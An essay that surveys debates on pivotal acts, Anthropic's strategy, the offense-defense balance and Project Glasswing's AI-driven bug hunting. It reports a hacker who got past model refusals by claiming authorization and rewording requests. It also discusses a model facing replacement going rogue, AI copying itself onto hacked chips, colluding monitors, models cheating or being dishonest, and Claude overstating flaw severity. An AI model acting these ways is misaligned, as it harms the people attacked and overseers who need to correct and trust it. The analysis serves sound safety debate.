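One reader found a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attacker wins, its attack is a successful pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be as difficult as Herd says. If they are that difficult, the attacker can't stop others from building new AGIs and displacing it. This is a good objection, but the danger remains, because a pivotal act might be possible but so bloody that careful people put it off until someone worse carries it out.

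Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. Steve Byrnes, who reached a conclusion similar to Herd's, bases his case on such an advantage. Others suggested that every AGI owner would have superhuman advice, which would be to cooperate if a fight was likely to ruin everyone. Someone also argued that more players could mean more deterrence, because an aggressor would have to face all the others at once. That seems doubtful if an attacker can prepare in secret and win before the others respond.

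Herd didn't think any of these suggestions would work. He thought the world might survive a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. His remaining hope was that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would see the danger and get governments to agree to a moratorium. They would share the benefits widely and use their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. This would be a collective pivotal act, closer to Karnofsky's drastic measures than to burning GPUs.

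### One reading of Anthropic's strategy

In 2022, Critch was thankful that no successful AGI lab seemed to be planning a pivotal act on its own. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), LessWrong user CA23 argued that Anthropic is heading for one. CA23 infers from the company's behavior that its strategy is to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and spend its lead over competitors on alignment research, and finally complete the intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress that could follow once AI does the work of improving AI) and gamble on a pivotal act.

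The second step is close to Karnofsky's 2023 case for a careful company with a lead. CA23 objects that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, while Magma has at least six months. Even a month could matter a lot if Karnofsky is right about how much work human-level AI could do in a short time. But some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many AIs are available, and people would need time to check the results before trusting a much stronger system.

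CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but gives several arguments in its favor. Lasting safety from AI catastrophe is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full. It might even be the best plan if the risk of misalignment turns out to be negligible. Anthropic's commercial success helps it influence policy, and the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 also describes Anthropic's models as obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways. Another argument is that people today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power for itself. This last argument fits a pivotal act much better than defensive deployment, since Karnofsky wants to leave existing governments mostly in place.

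This is one critic's reading, and Anthropic's chief executive describes the strategy very differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) denies that the company is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says it aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to make competitors adopt them. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He sees AI as one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, which is the central idea of defensive deployment. But he also wants legislation to slow progress at the frontier and international coordination with China, a combination closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a pivotal act.

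Outsiders can observe how fast Anthropic is moving, which is direct evidence about CA23's first step. The pause and the pivotal act haven't happened yet, and the company's behavior so far is much weaker evidence about those. Amodei's account doesn't settle whether the company would take those steps, because a company could sincerely prefer a slower, shared approach and still gamble if that approach failed. He concedes that being ahead makes it easier to move other companies toward better practices but also speeds up the field.

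Anthropic has made one small commitment to slow down on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a first step. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI, might follow once AI self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. But if CA23 is right that the company's lead will be under a month, a single wait could use up about half of it or more, so Anthropic could not wait much longer unless an agreement or a law also slowed its rivals.

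## Could the defenders win, and what has happened so far?

A lead over careless developers helps only if defenders can use the extra time to build protection. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that they can. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that in many scenarios, powerful AGIs with good intentions would fail to stop out-of-control ones.

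The defenders could lose because attacking may be easier than defending, or because people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it do what defense requires. The defenders may also lack resources, and they may have to stop people from building bad AGIs in the first place.

Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. He thinks only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly stopping everyone from building AGI, handing the defense to friendly AGIs that no longer accept human correction, or setting up an enormous defense system after an AGI disaster. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AGI so aggressively.

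The trust problem is awkward for Karnofsky because it follows from his own premise. If developers can't tell a safe system from one that is waiting for a chance to do harm, they have good reason to restrict both. A safe AI would then have to work under tight limits while defending the world against an unrestricted rogue AI.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered Byrnes in a footnote to his 2023 post on "success without dignity". He thinks Byrnes assumes that mass destruction is fairly simple to cause and that only draconian measures could stop it. Karnofsky sees little sign of this in history. Capable people who want widespread destruction, even if it harms them too, are rare but occasionally appear, and they haven't managed to cause it. Individuals have done great damage by building a following or taking over a government, but Karnofsky considers that very different.

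Karnofsky also repeats his argument that safe AI throughout the economy would leave a misaligned system little room to grow and might deter it from attacking. He thinks that if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, a fairly small number of human survivors might be enough to defeat an attack. He suspects that aligning AI may take far fewer resources than Byrnes assumes.

The historical argument is more reassuring about methods that need little skill than about methods that were too difficult for the people who wanted to use them, because AI could supply the missing skill. The absence of a successful attempt to kill everyone is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to record one. Still, Karnofsky claims only that it is wrong to assume by default that destruction is easy.

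Karnofsky's point about deterrence depends on what a misaligned AI would lose by waiting. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that a model whose developer will replace it within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning, however small. Most such attempts would fail, and the failures would warn people, but defenders would have to survive all of them.

If alignment turns out to be impossible or requires a lot of extra resources, the rest of Karnofsky's reply matters much less. In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), Byrnes makes this point against the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that good people would use powerful good AIs to stop bad people from making bad ones. Byrnes replies that this plan can't work if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI good.

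### How fast would the danger arrive?

Byrnes has since become, if anything, more pessimistic about defense. In an August 2025 interview, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he told Liron Shapira that he is "very strongly on the offense side". He argues that destroying things is easier than creating them, and that an AI that breaks into a computer chip can run another copy of itself there. He expects future AI to need only one chip per copy, so each successful hack would make the next one easier, which he compares to a zombie film.

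*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses an idea of Paul Christiano's that is close to Karnofsky's economic argument. Christiano suggested that aligned AIs could use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet, such as unsecured chips, unclaimed profits and people who are easy to manipulate.

Byrnes replies that the amount of free energy depends on the ability of the AI looking for it, so an environment with nothing left for a mediocre AI could be full of opportunities for a superintelligent one. He expects a new kind of AI, with algorithms like those of the human brain, to go from almost useless to far beyond human ability in two years at most. He thinks the first superintelligent AGI could crush or outbid all the mediocre ones, even if they had been at work everywhere for five years.

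One reader objected that a weaker version of the new AI would come first, probably on far larger computers and perhaps combined with today's language models. This version could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's graphics chip, so defenders would have some time with AI of the same kind.

Byrnes also expected language models to remain productivity tools and never become autonomous researchers, a forecast that has held up poorly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that an OpenAI model has refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Progress in language models seems to support Karnofsky's expectation of many developers with roughly comparable systems. But Byrnes's argument against defense depends mostly on how fast a different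 kind of AI would improve, and progress in language models is little evidence of that.

### Many layers, but also many targets

A 2025 analysis of the offense-defense balance looks at the question one field at a time. Its writers call their ratings speculative.

| Field | Who has the advantage now | What AI could do for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Detect new pathogens sooner and speed up countermeasures |
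| Computer security | Attackers, moderately | Patch flaws automatically and prove that software lacks certain flaws |
| Mass propaganda | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Check claims and support better decisions |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Warn people when someone is manipulating them |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Improve surveillance, response times and infrastructure |
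| Control of money and resources | Uncertain | Take up economic opportunities before a hostile AI can |

The writers recommend many imperfect layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses. Suppose attacks have to get past three independent layers, each of which misses 20% of them. Only 0.8% would get past all three.

But if winning in any one field is enough for a takeover, the attacker can choose the one with the weakest defenses. If defenders had a 95% chance of successfully defending each of five fields, with outcomes again independent, their chance of defending all five would be only about 77%. Defensive deployment could make software very secure and still fail to stop an attack that uses a pathogen.

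The writers also describe a legal asymmetry. Defensive AIs have to obey the law because the people or organizations that own them are liable for what they do, while a hostile AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people. Without the owner's permission, perhaps only a police AI could lawfully shut down somebody else's system, and only if that system was breaking the law in its jurisdiction. If an AI could take over legally, nobody would have the authority to stop it.

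Law-abiding AI can't compete with misaligned AI for the proceeds of crime, though it can help the police reduce them. This leaves a gap in the idea that safe AI would outcompete misaligned AI for resources. Lawful defenders do have advantages, including money, staff, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. A government could also give its defensive AI more freedom, but that might threaten its own citizens. The writers conclude that the balance is uncertain and that a world with many powerful AIs could remain in danger even if developers solved alignment.

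Barak is also less sure about biology than about computers. An attacker would need materials and equipment as well as information, but information may be a bigger obstacle for bioweapons than for other weapons of mass destruction. He expects freely available models to supply that information eventually. He thinks training models to refuse dangerous questions delays this, and that people should use the time to set up early detection of viruses, rapid vaccine production and screening of DNA orders. Safe AI could help with some of this work, but people would have to build and pay for much of it.

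### Project Glasswing

Barak thinks defenders will probably win in computer security in the end. Software is insecure partly because companies profit more from adding features than from fixing flaws, which often harm others rather than the company. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies can do both. AI might also prove mathematically that widely used programs are secure, and it could do the work of a round-the-clock security team for a small business.

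Barak's caveats are about the period before this happens. Attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, and places such as hospitals and city halls often can't afford staff to install every patch, so flaws stay dangerous on their computers long after a fix exists.

Anthropic began a large practical test of hardening on April 7, 2026. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for a general release, so it gave the model to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

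Fixing flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies using a less capable Claude model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

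Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public records about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counts 202 fixed flaws out of the 26,153 that Anthropic said it had found. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Both are under 2% of the total, though humans had not reviewed many of the unfixed findings, and some were presumably false alarms. Claude also seems to have overstated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

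Other critics doubted that Mythos was special. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and he criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

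Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos had made a practical difference in finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found a single minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software.

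This result is somewhat worrying for hardening, because attackers need working exploits more than defenders do. Exploits also help defenders by proving that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos saves people time by raising fewer false alarms.

### Was this defensive deployment?

Project Glasswing partly fits Karnofsky's definition of defensive deployment. Anthropic held back a powerful system and then quickly used it to make the world harder to attack, because it expected other developers to release similar systems without adequate safeguards. However, Anthropic's updates on the project don't use that term, and *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls it a "differential access program". Anthropic was mainly worried about people misusing AI for hacking, while Karnofsky is mainly concerned about AI with dangerous aims of its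 own, though secure software would help against both.

The defenders' head start was short. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic on June 2, reports that the company added about 150 organizations to the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, and that it expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may have had one already, since Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), from May 14, cites outside tests in which GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed to match Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. On June 9, nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against misuse.

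Nine weeks is little time to repair the world's software, and AI can advance considerably in that period. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. In February, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

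Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, thinks developers can't keep these abilities away from attackers for long. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he describes a not very skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models that the companies had authorized the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged a violation only ten times, and he got past each refusal by rewording his request. Uren expects that a freely downloadable model could now do the same, so he wants governments to concentrate on better security. If he is right, hardening is more urgent, and defenders can't count on a long lead.

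### Simulated attacks and a real flaw

AISI also has AI agents attack simulated computer networks, where an agent must complete many steps on its own to reach a goal. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations. According to Epoch AI, it completed the one called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

AISI built these networks with flaws that an attacker could exploit one after another, so the results are better evidence about poorly secured networks than about hardened ones. But many of the smaller organizations Barak worries about probably have poorly secured networks, so defenders would have to harden those too.

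Hardening worked much as intended with a flaw that Mythos found in wolfSSL, cryptography software that billions of devices use. Mythos wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and, for instance, set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. When Anthropic publicly described the flaw in May, a patch already existed and the company had not yet published the full technical details.

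Here the defenders learned of the danger before attackers could read about it. But a patch protects only the devices that receive it, and Anthropic acknowledges that patches often take a long time to reach them. Other people may also find the same flaws. Garrity counts 18 cases in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and attackers could presumably have found some of those flaws too.

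### Can people trust the AI that defends them?

Hardening most of the world's software would require giving AI access to much of it, and an AI that can repair a security system can usually also damage it. Barak accepts that current models can be dishonest and disobey instructions, and that attackers can trick them with carefully written prompts. These faults give people a reason to withhold the access that defense requires, which is the trust problem Byrnes raised.

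Barak is still fairly optimistic about using AI to watch AI. He thinks current models suffer from "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat on a task or pursue it too eagerly but don't secretly work toward an unrelated goal. If so, a model that does the work and another that monitors it are unlikely to conspire, and adding monitors raises the chance that one will catch a failure. He accepts that more capable models might start to scheme. Extra monitors could then be useless, because they might all be working together.

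Until developers can rule that out, they could let AI find flaws and propose repairs, and have people approve each change. Project Glasswing worked roughly this way for open-source software, and the time people needed to check and fix the flaws limited its progress.
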